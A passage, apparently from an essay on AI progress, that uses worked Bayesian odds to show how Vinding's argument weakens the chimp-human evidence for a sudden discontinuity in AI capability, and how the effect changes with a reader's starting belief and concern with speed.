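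Vinding's argument can thus remove nearly all of the increase, but it cannot push the forecast below the original 10 percent, because it only weakens a piece of evidence for a jump. A forecast below 10 percent would require evidence that is less likely if a jump is coming, such as decades of smooth progress in AI. If that record were half as likely with a jump coming as without one, the odds would fall to 0.6 to 9, or about 6 percent.

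The argument matters more to someone who starts less certain. If they start at even odds, the same two weights give 75 percent and 55 percent, a difference of 20 points instead of 13.

Vinding's argument matters less to someone who cares mainly about speed. Suppose that even without a discontinuity, there is a 40 percent chance that rapid refinements will bring extremely fast growth. If the chimp-human case raises the odds of a discontinuity threefold, to a 25 percent chance, the total chance of extremely fast change is 25 percent plus 40 percent of the remaining 75, or 55 percent. If it raises the odds only 1.2-fold, the total is about 47 percent. The argument therefore cuts the chance of a discontinuity by about half but the chance of extremely fast change by only about a seventh.
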